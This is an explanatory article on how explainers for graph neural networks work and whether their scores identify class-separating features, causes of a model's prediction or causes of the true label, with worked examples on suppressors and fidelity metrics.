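# Do explainers of graph neural networks find the causes of a prediction or only features that separate the classes?

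## How graph neural networks classify and what their explainers return

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. The nodes might be atoms in a molecule, joined by chemical bonds, or documents, joined by citations. Each node usually has a list of numbers, called its features, such as a code for the chemical element or a count of the words in the document. People use GNNs to screen drugs, recommend products and detect fraud. Trained GNNs are hard to interpret, so researchers have built explainers, which are methods that score or select the nodes, edges or features said to matter for a GNN's prediction.

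Most work on explainers concerns two tasks. In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node from the node and its surroundings. In graph classification, the model predicts a single label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic (causes genetic mutations).

### Message passing

Neural networks for graphs go back to the 2000s. The common description of them today comes from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who wanted to predict the quantum properties of small organic molecules and noticed that at least eight published models followed one scheme. Every node $v$ holds a vector $h_v$, which at the start is just its features. In each round the node collects a message from each neighbour $w$, adds the messages up, and computes a new vector from the sum and its old vector:

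$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge, and training fits the functions $M$ and $U$. To classify a whole graph, a readout function combines the final vectors of all nodes, often by adding them.

In an example graph, four nodes are connected in a row, A–B–C–D, and each has one number as its feature. Each node receives its neighbours' current numbers as messages and adds them to its own number.

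| Node | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 |
| C | 0 | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 |
| D | 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

A readout that sums the nodes' numbers gives 36 for the graph. A real GNN uses vectors instead of single numbers and applies learned weights and a non-linear function in every round, but information travels the same way. After one round, A's number depends on A and B, and after two it also depends on C. D is three steps away, so it cannot affect A until the third round.

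Three architectures recur in the literature on explainers, and they differ mainly in how they combine the messages. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, uses plain sums:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the node's own vector. The table above shows a GIN with $\epsilon = 0$ and an MLP that leaves its input unchanged. Xu and colleagues chose the sum because it preserves counts, whereas an average is the same for a node with two identical neighbours as for a node with three. GIN is still in use, for example in *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026), a paper on grouping graphs without labels.

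*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the slightly older Graph Convolutional Network (GCN) to classify documents in citation networks with only 20 labelled examples per class. Each node counts as its own neighbour, and the message from $u$ to $v$ is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's number of connections, including the one to itself. Messages from well-connected nodes therefore count for less. In the example the values of $d$ are 2, 3, 3 and 2, so before any learned weights are applied B receives $2/3 + 1/\sqrt{6} + 0 \approx 1.08$, compared with 3 from the plain sum.

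GATv2, a graph attention network, learns how much each neighbour should count. For every edge it computes a score from the two vectors at its ends,

$$e(h_i, h_j) = a^{\top}\,\text{LeakyReLU}\big(W\,[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big),$$

where $W$ and $a$ are learned weights, the double bar joins two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU is a simple non-linear function. A softmax turns the scores around a node into positive weights that sum to 1, and the node takes the weighted average of its neighbours' transformed vectors. If C's neighbours B and D had scores of 0 and 1.1, their weights would be about 0.25 and 0.75, and the average of their starting values 2.75. The "v2" marks a repair. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that each attention unit in the original GAT ranks possible neighbours in the same order whichever node receives the messages. On a lookup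 puzzle in which different nodes need different neighbours, a single-unit GAT could not fit even its training data, while GATv2 reached 100% on training and test data.

### What goes in and what comes out

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern that most later work follows. The explainer takes a trained GNN, an input graph and the model's prediction, and returns a small part of the graph and a small set of node features. It usually scores each edge or node, then applies a cut-off to select the explanation subgraph. The user often picks the cut-off, as Ying and colleagues did when they set it at ten edges for molecules, so the size of such a subgraph is not a finding about the model.

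Post-hoc explainers work on a model that is already trained. The four-node example shows how their families differ. Suppose the output to explain is A's number after two rounds, which is 6. In terms of the starting features, it equals $2x_A + 2x_B + x_C$.

**Gradients.** The gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. In the example, the gradients for A, B, C and D are 2, 2, 1 and 0. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) adapted this idea from image models in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, which they believed was the first work devoted to explaining graph networks. Their sensitivity analysis scores an input by its squared gradient. A variant, guided backpropagation, sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, which keeps only the inputs that increase the output.

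Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only input and it plainly made the difference. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for absence, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

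$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output between baseline and input. For the flat function, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so $x$ receives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in output. With a baseline of all zeros, the four-node example gives scores of 2, 4, 0 and 0, which sum to 6. C now scores 0 because its feature equals the baseline, even though raising it would raise the output.

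**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)**, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output among the units of the last layer according to what each contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer down to the input. Under suitable conditions, the total stays the same throughout. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) adapted LRP to GNNs by giving relevance to walks, the routes that messages take from the first layer to the last. In the example, five walks end at A. A→A→A and A→B→A each have a relevance of 1, B→A→A and B→B→A each have 2, and C→B→A has 0. These scores contain more information than node scores because they separate what B sent in the first round from what it sent in the second. The number of walks grows exponentially with depth, but *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural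 Networks* (2026) offers algorithms that find the most relevant ones in polynomial time.

Baldassarre and Azizpour compared LRP with the two gradient methods on a toy epidemic, in which a sick person infects a neighbour through physical contact unless the neighbour is immune. For one newly infected person, sensitivity analysis assigned high relevance to that person's own initial state. Guided backpropagation assigned high relevance to the sick neighbour but very little to the contact between them. LRP gave positive scores to the neighbour's sickness and to the contact, and a negative score to the person's initial health. Baldassarre and Azizpour found LRP's explanation the most natural. Two explanations of the same prediction can nevertheless differ without either being wrong, because they can be correct answers to different questions.

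**Learned masks.** GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues presented as the first general method for any GNN and any graph task, multiplies every edge by a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form a mask, which it adjusts by gradient descent so that the model keeps its prediction while the mask stays small. A second mask does the same for node features. Each new explanation needs a new optimisation. PGExplainer, introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), avoids this by training one small network on many graphs. The network uses the GNN's vectors for an edge's two end nodes to compute a score for keeping that edge. Once trained, it explains unseen graphs without further fitting, up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer in the paper's tests.

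**Subgraph search.** Edges with high scores may be scattered over the graph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces SubgraphX, which searches directly for a connected subgraph. It starts from the full graph and prunes nodes, using Monte Carlo tree search to concentrate on promising branches. It scores each candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The candidate is one player, and each nearby node is another. The score is a weighted average, over groups $S$ of the other players, of the change in the model's output when the candidate is added, $f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)$. SubgraphX estimates this average from a sample of groups.

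Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both divide the full change in output among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each input half the credit because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

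Surrogate methods, a smaller family that includes GraphLIME and PGM-Explainer, fit a simpler model that imitates the GNN and interpret that model instead (*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, 2025). XGNN, from another small family, generates a new graph that the GNN assigns to a given class with high probability, so it describes the class rather than any single prediction.

**Self-explaining models** produce the explanation as a step in making the prediction. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which one module selects a subgraph, which serves as the explanation, and a second predicts the label from that subgraph. Both modules train together. Kakkad and colleagues warn that this design often reduces accuracy, and that post-hoc explainers may pick out features that merely correlate with the task.

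### Interventions

Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value, leaving the system's other mechanisms unchanged, and observing the result. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023) uses the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which $do(X := x)$ replaces whatever normally determines $X$ with the fixed value $x$. The expression $P(Y \mid do(x))$ is then the distribution of $Y$ under that intervention.

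This is easy with a GNN because anyone who has the model can edit the input and run the model again. In the four-node graph, setting B's feature to 0 lowers the output at A from 6 to 2. Deleting the edge between A and B instead lowers it to 1. Setting D's feature to 0 doesn't change the output at A.

Comparing graphs as they occur is different from intervening on them. In a collection of such four-node graphs where B and D tend to be large together, the graphs with a large D would have larger outputs at A on average, so D would look like a good indicator of the output. But changing D alone would not change the output at A, because D's messages do not reach A in two rounds.

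Editing a model's input shows how the model behaves, but learning how a molecule behaves requires making a different molecule and testing it on living cells.

### A marked nitro group

Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both tested their explainers on 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Both papers call this dataset MUTAG, but *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Pahwa and colleagues, 2023) calls it Mutagenicity and uses MUTAG for a set of 188 molecules. Suppose a GNN predicts that one of the 4,337 molecules is mutagenic, and an explainer marks its nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens.

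When an explainer highlights the bonds of a nitro group in a molecule, readers may draw different conclusions. One may conclude that nitro groups are more common among the mutagenic molecules in the data. Another may conclude that the model's output would change if the nitro group were removed. A chemist may conclude that the nitro group makes the molecule mutagenic. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and the picture is the same in every case, so readers can't tell from the picture alone which conclusion is right.

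GNNExplainer marked a carbon ring along with the nitro group. Ying and colleagues counted this as correct, but Luo and colleagues counted the ring as a mistake because carbon rings occur often in both classes and so are "not discriminative". How often rings occur in each class is a fact about the dataset, and a GNN could still depend on them. If it gave a high output only when a nitro group sits on a ring, removing the ring would change the prediction even though rings do not separate the classes. Luo and colleagues themselves say that a carbon ring together with an NH₂ or NO₂ group is known to be mutagenic.

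## Separating the classes, driving the prediction and causing the label

The three conclusions that readers may draw from a marked nitro group correspond to three exactly defined properties. In the formulas below, $X_j$ is one part of the input, such as a node's feature or the presence of a chemical group. $X_{-j}$ is the rest of the input, $Y$ is the true class and $f$ is the model's output.

### The definitions

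**A class-separating feature** has a distribution that depends on the class. For some pair of classes $y$ and $y'$,

$$P(X_j \mid Y = y) \neq P(X_j \mid Y = y').$$

Any difference counts, however small. The formula does not include the model, so the answer is the same for every model trained on the data.

**A cause of the prediction** is a part of the input that changes the output when someone changes that part alone. For an input $x$ and some other value $x_j'$,

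$$f(x_j', x_{-j}) \neq f(x_j, x_{-j}).$$

This formula contains the model and one input. The true class and the other graphs in the dataset play no role.

**A cause of the label** changes the class when something sets it to a different value in the process that generates the data. Let $Y_{X_j := x}$ be the class that a case would have if an intervention set $X_j$ to $x$ and everything that depends on $X_j$ then followed. For some values $x$ and $x'$,

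$$P\big(Y_{X_j := x} \neq Y_{X_j := x'}\big) > 0.$$

The model is absent again. To check this property, one needs an experiment or well-founded assumptions about how the data arose.

The last two definitions are easy to confuse because both involve interventions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate symbols for the property of a real object and the number that a program receives. The two are normally equal, but anyone can change the number without changing the object. For GNNs, *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) warns that a large effect of deleting edges shows only that the output is sensitive to that deletion, and does not establish a causal effect in the process that generated the data.

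Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give nearly the same three definitions for features in general, calling them marginal statistical, functional and causal relevance. Because the definitions address different questions, they don't look for a single correct notion of importance. They prove that the marginal statistical and causal definitions coincide if an experimenter assigns $X_j$ at random. In that setting, $X_j$ is unrelated to the outcome exactly when intervening on it leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged. The nitro groups in the mutagenicity data were not assigned to molecules at random, so that result doesn't apply there.

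Their causal definition compares the distributions $P(Y \mid do(x))$ for different values of $x$. This averages over cases, which can hide a cause. Suppose the class is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match (exclusive or, XOR). Turning over either coin always changes the class. But the class is 1 half the time whatever the first coin shows, so the first coin does not separate the classes, and its average effect on the class is zero. It is still a cause of the label under the case-by-case definition above.

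A shortcut is a feature that the model uses and that predicts the label in the training data without causing it. Because the model's output depends on the features it uses, intervening on a shortcut changes the output. An explainer that marks a shortcut has therefore found a real cause of the prediction. One can object that the shortcut does not cause the label, but that objection applies to the model and its training data, not to the explainer.

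### An example with three nodes

Suppose every graph in a dataset has three nodes, and each node carries one number. The process first draws the label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It then draws noise $d$ from a standard normal distribution and fills in the nodes:

$$a = y + d, \qquad b = d, \qquad c = y.$$

The trained model computes $a - b$ and predicts its sign. A GNN can do this if each node's features also identify which of the three nodes it is. Because $a - b = y$, the model is always right.

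Node $a$ separates the classes because its values centre on +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A classifier that uses only the sign of $a$ is right unless the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is 84%. Node $a$ is also a cause of the prediction, since adding 1 to it adds 1 to the output.

Node $b$ has the same distribution in both classes, so a classifier that uses only $b$ is no more accurate than chance. But adding 1 to $b$ lowers the model's output by 1, and setting $b$ to zero in every graph reduces the model's accuracy from 100% to 84%, the accuracy with $a$ alone.

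Node $c$ separates the classes perfectly and has no effect on the output.

None of the nodes causes the label, because the process draws the label first and never changes it. About 95% of graphs in which $a$ happens to be 1.5 have the label +1, compared with half of the graphs in which someone has set $a$ to 1.5. By the definition above, $a$ is a shortcut. That definition is broad enough to include a symptom that a doctor uses to recognise a disease, even though the symptom works well for as long as the disease keeps producing it.

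Now take the graph with $y = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, so that the nodes carry 1.5, 0.5 and 1 and the output is 1. The gradients of $a - b$ are 1, −1 and 0 everywhere. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the node's value, and the scores are

$$(1.5,\; -0.5,\; 0).$$

The scores sum to 1, the change in output from the baseline. They track causes of the prediction. Node $b$ has a nonzero score although it carries no information about the class, and $c$ scores zero although it reveals the class completely. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom that requires any attribution method to give a score of zero to a variable that the function ignores. However, a variable that the function uses can also score zero. In a graph where $d$ is 0, $b$ scores zero but is still a cause of the prediction.

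The scores can look odd even when they are correct. If $y = 1$ and $d = -2$, the nodes carry −1, −2 and 1, and their scores are −1, 2 and 0. The model correctly predicts +1, but the only positive score goes to the node that is unrelated to the class. The scores still describe this model accurately, because $a$ alone would have given the wrong answer and $b$ corrected it.

All eight combinations of the properties can occur.

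| Separates the classes | Causes the prediction | Causes the label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A toxic group that the model relies on |
| Yes | Yes | No | Node $a$, and shortcuts generally |
| Yes | No | Yes | A toxic group that the model ignores because it uses a correlated feature |
| Yes | No | No | Node $c$ |
| No | Yes | Yes | One of the two coins, in a model that computes XOR |
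| No | Yes | No | Node $b$ |
| No | No | Yes | One of the two coins, in a model that ignores it |
| No | No | No | Pure noise that the model ignores |

Raskutti and colleagues also define conditional relevance, which asks whether a feature adds information about the class once all the other features are known. None of the three nodes is relevant in this sense, because node $c$ alone determines the label, and so do $a$ and $b$ together. A particular model can still rely entirely on a feature that adds no information to the others.

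### Suppressors

Node $b$ is a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the class but that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. Psychologists discussed such variables as early as the 1940s. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker in the blood whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that is given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease depends on sex.

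*Feature salience* (2026) distinguishes suppressors from confounded features. In confounding, an unobserved variable influences both the feature and the class, so the feature carries information about the class. In suppression, the class and the suppressor both influence a third feature, called a collider, but the suppressor alone carries no information about the class. For example, a watermark on a photograph is confounded if photographers of one kind of animal tend to add it, and it is a suppressor if it appears at random and partly covers the animal.

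*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a numerical example. A patient has diabetes with probability 0.15 and eats before a blood test despite being told not to. Glucose is $G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$, where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for diabetes and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. Suppose the reading is 140. After 60 grams of carbohydrate, a healthy patient would average 109 and a diabetic one 149, so the probability of diabetes is about 94%. After 100 grams, the averages are 125 and 165, and the probability is about 2%. For the same reading, a good model therefore lowers its estimate as $C$ rises. Under ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast then counts as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader could conclude that it protects against the disease.

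### The argument for requiring an association

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that misreadings like these are as much the fault of the methods as of the reader. People use explanations to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries and to find things worth changing. Haufe and colleagues argue that in each case people assume a feature called important is related to the target. They turn this assumption into a requirement, the statistical association property, which states that any feature a method gives a significant non-zero score must be statistically dependent on the true class. In the terms used here, only class-separating features may count as important. They present this as a necessary condition and don't claim that it is sufficient.

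Most popular methods fail it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores on paper for a problem with two features. Both features contain normally distributed noise, with correlation $r$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and only the first contains the class. The best possible classifier is linear, and the ratio of its weights is

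$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,r\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

Whenever the noise is correlated, the best classifier uses the suppressor. If $r = 0.9$ and the informative feature is three times as noisy as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times that of the informative feature in magnitude, so keeping only the top-ranked features does not remove the suppressor.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, permutation importance, counterfactual explanations and two common versions of Shapley values all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. LIME fits a simple model around one input, and permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy. A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero, including the activation pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, and FIRM, which measures how much the model's average output varies with the feature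 across the data. The successful methods all use the correlations in the training data, whereas many of the others use only the model.

The proofs concern a linear classifier, but they also matter for GNNs. A GNN can compute a linear function of its inputs, as in the three-node example, and several GNN explainers use gradients, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values. These explainers are therefore not guaranteed to ignore suppressors in a GNN.

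Wilming, Budding and colleagues ran a benchmark with 100 datasets, each containing 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class affected patches in the upper left and lower left. A strong noise pattern affected the upper left and upper right, so the upper-right pixels were useful only for cancelling noise. Linear classifiers reached near-perfect accuracy when the class signal was strongest. The researchers measured how often each method scored a class-related pixel above an unrelated one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at around 0.6. Layer-wise relevance propagation and a Shapley method did moderately well, and the activation pattern, FIRM and two related methods came close to 1. In one dataset the researchers inspected more closely, relevance propagation and the permutation methods gave the upper right, which contained only noise, much more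 importance than the lower left, which contained a class signal.

These results show that many scores do not track class separation, but not that the scores misdescribe the classifiers. The benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is related to the class, but a classifier that cancels noise also depends on the upper-right pixels. The benchmark would therefore penalize a method that reported this dependence perfectly.

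### The argument for reporting what the model uses

The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. Janzing and colleagues defend it with the example of a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, applied to data where the two inputs are always equal. One way to compute Shapley values fills in missing features with values typical of cases that share the known features. When both inputs are 1, this method gives the ignored input a score of 1/4. Janzing and colleagues object that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. They argue that one should measure an input's effect by setting it and letting the others vary as they usually do, which gives the ignored input a score of zero.

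*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls these the observational and interventional versions of Shapley values. For a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. On the three-node graph with $y = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, this gives the same result as Integrated Gradients, but the other methods give very different results.

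| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Observational Shapley values | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Activation pattern (same for every graph) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The activation pattern correctly shows that $b$ is unrelated to the class, and it meets Haufe and colleagues' requirement. But it gives $c$, which the model does not use, as high a score as $a$. Observational Shapley values rank $c$ first and still give $b$ a small score, so they do not exactly match either class separation or the model's behaviour.

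Haufe and colleagues answer that the word "use" is unclear. In one of their examples, as in this one, the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor because the model has removed the suppressor's influence. They add that intervening on the suppressor in the real world would not change the output either. That is correct if $b$ is the source of the noise, because raising $b$ by 1 in the world then also raises $a$ by 1, and $a - b$ stays the same. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) divides a feature's total effect on a prediction into direct and indirect parts. Here the direct effect of $b$ is −1, its indirect effect through $a$ is +1, and the total is zero. Overwriting $b$ in the input file while leaving $a$ alone is a different intervention, and it does change the output.

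The direct effect matters when the link between $a$ and $b$ breaks. Suppose that after deployment a new sensor fills node $b$ with noise that is independent of the noise in $a$. The output becomes the label plus two separate noises, and accuracy falls from 100% to 76%, lower than if the model ignored $b$. An engineer who had seen only the activation pattern would have no reason to check that sensor.

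The association requirement also fails when features determine the class only in combination. In the XOR example, neither coin alone is associated with the class, so a method that obeys the requirement must call both unimportant, although together they determine the class. Martin and Haufe, who support the requirement, now accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. Their method, cc-Shapley, considers features in combination, as ordinary Shapley values do, but it intervenes on the accompanying features instead of only observing them. This reduces the score of breakfast to zero in the diabetes example, but the user must already know the causal structure of the data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) stays closer to the activation pattern. It converts the weights of a local linear approximation into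 a pattern, which reduced the importance attributed to suppressors on a benchmark of non-linear image tasks.

The requirement also needs some interpretation for graphs. Two molecules have no common list of atoms, so it makes no sense to ask whether "the seventh bond" differs between the classes. Recurring patterns such as a nitro group can be compared across classes, but someone has to choose the patterns first.

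### What each purpose needs

For debugging, a developer needs to know which features cause the prediction. Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer who wants to prune unused features needs to know which ones the model uses, and Wilming, Budding and colleagues say that a feature's influence on the output may be useful for debugging. But to call a feature that influences the output a shortcut, the developer must also know that it does not cause the label, and no analysis of the model alone can establish that.

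Checks for discrimination need particular care because different standards of fairness correspond to different properties. Suppose $b$ encodes a protected attribute. The three-node model satisfies demographic parity, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar predictions. Raskutti and colleagues interpret this to mean that changing the attribute alone must not change the output, a requirement the model violates. A non-zero score for $b$ shows this violation, but it is not evidence of unequal outcomes between groups.

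Scientific discovery is usually a search for causes of the label, and class separation is at best a way to find candidates. Chen and colleagues simulated such a search with data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random, computed an artificial drug response from them with added noise, and fitted a sparse linear model. Ranking genes by observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional ones. A sparse model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, so interventional values, which are faithful to the model, miss true causes that it leaves out. Observational values spread credit over the whole group, including genes that have no effect on the response, which is acceptable when the goal is a list of candidates to test in the laboratory.

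Chen and colleagues also ran a test in which the interventional scores did better. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score equals the change from setting that feature to its average. The test does illustrate that such scores are good for finding changes that alter the model's decision.

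Advice to an applicant on how to obtain a better decision is called recourse. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the applicant's real situation changes. It describes advice that achieves only acceptance as advice to fool the predictor. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) likewise treats auditing a model and advising a person as separate goals of explanation. Good advice has to name a cause of the label that also changes the prediction, directly or through its effects.

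Advice that ignores the label can also stop working once people follow it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. They are no more able to repay than before, so the model becomes less accurate, and after the lender retrains it, the advice no longer works. In experiments on real and partly synthetic credit data, models that accounted for how people's actions affect both their features and their true outcomes gave people less incentive to game the score.

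A chemist who wants a safer molecule has the same problem as the loan applicant. A change that lowers the GNN's output may leave the molecule just as mutagenic.

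## What it means to remove part of a graph, and how the effect is measured

Testing whether part of a graph causes a prediction requires changing that part. In a table of numbers, this means replacing one number with another, but a graph allows more kinds of change. A researcher can test an edge by deleting it, setting its weight to zero or blocking the message that travels along it. They can test a node by overwriting its features, cutting its edges or both. They can also leave the explanation subgraph alone and change everything around it.

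The choice of perturbation affects the result. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) compared seven published measures of faithfulness. Some zero out node features, some delete edges (all or a random subset), and some multiply parts of the graph by the explainer's scores. They proved that, for suitable models and graphs, switching from one set of perturbations to another can move a score across its whole range. Their experiment is weaker evidence. Changing the perturbation reordered three models that select their own subgraphs, but the models that changed places had scores only a few points apart, about as much as scores varied between training runs.

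Deleting an edge and setting its weight to zero can give different results. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) ranked explainers by a faithfulness score under both kinds of removal, and the top three differed on five of six datasets. This is partly because some GNN layers add the sender's vector to a term computed from the edge weight, so the sender's features stay in the message even when the weight is zero.

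### Necessity and sufficiency fidelity

Most studies measure the effect of removal with two scores. Let $S$ be the explanation subgraph of a graph $G$, let $G \setminus S$ be what remains without it, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the class in question. Necessity fidelity, written Fid+, is the average fall in probability when the explanation is missing. Sufficiency fidelity, written Fid−, is the average fall when only the explanation is present:

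$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(G_i) - p(G_i \setminus S_i)\big], \qquad \text{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(G_i) - p(S_i)\big]$$

A high Fid+ indicates a necessary explanation and a low Fid− a sufficient one.

Suppose a molecule has a nitro group attached to a carbon ring, and an explainer marks only the nitro group. Suppose also that the model gives the class "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 if the molecule meets some condition and 0.2 otherwise. The scores then depend on what that condition is.

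| Condition for an output of 0.9 | Output without the nitro group | Output for the nitro group alone | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nitro group | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A nitro group and a ring | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A nitro group or a ring | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If the model needs both the nitro group and the ring, the nitro group is necessary but not sufficient. If either is enough, the nitro group is sufficient but not necessary. Removing it from a molecule that also has the ring then leaves the prediction unchanged, so Fid+ is zero, even though the model responds to nitro groups in molecules without a ring.

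Some studies combine the two scores into one. The difference Fid+ − Fid− is 0.7, 0 and 0 for the three models. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) instead gives the characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. This score is 0.82, 0.42 and 0, so it distinguishes the second and third models, which have the same difference.

Published versions of Fid+ and Fid− also differ. Amara and colleagues take absolute differences, so a part that lowers the probability counts as much as one that raises it. Many versions use the true label instead of the model's own prediction, which mixes the model's accuracy into the score. Suppose a group of atoms leads a model to misclassify a molecule, and removing the group corrects the mistake. A common version that counts correct answers then records −1 for this molecule, although the group caused the prediction. Names and descriptions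 vary too. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) mentions "sufficiency" as another name for Fid+. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes Fid+ as preservation of the prediction, but its formula counts changed predictions.

Both scores also fail to penalize large explanations. An explainer that marks the whole graph gets a perfect Fid−, because keeping every edge leaves the output unchanged. In the four-node graph A–B–C–D with two rounds of messages, deleting the edge A–B lowers the output at A from 6 to 1. Deleting all three edges also lowers it to 1, so an explanation padded with C–D, which cannot affect A, gets the same Fid+. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation at random, since padding then lowers the chance of deleting a relevant edge.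 They tested this on a self-explaining model by enlarging its explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. Their score fell from 54 to 34, while a version of Fid+ that deletes a random share of the explanation rose only from 18 to 21.

### Graphs unlike the training data

Deleting a nitro group from a molecule's graph also makes the graph smaller and leaves the neighbouring carbon atom without a bond that it would have in any real molecule. If the output changes, the group is by definition a cause of the prediction. But the change may come from the model's erratic behaviour on damaged graphs, rather than from a reliance on nitro groups to recognise mutagens, which is what readers usually infer from a high Fid+. This problem is called distribution shift, and it arises because a model's outputs are trustworthy only on inputs like those in its training data.

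The problem is worse for Fid−. A nitro group has two bonds, while the molecules in the mutagenicity data have about 30 atoms on average. Amara and colleagues gave a trained GIN only the fragments that explain why certain molecules are toxic. The model's internal vectors for the fragments were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified the fragments as non-toxic.

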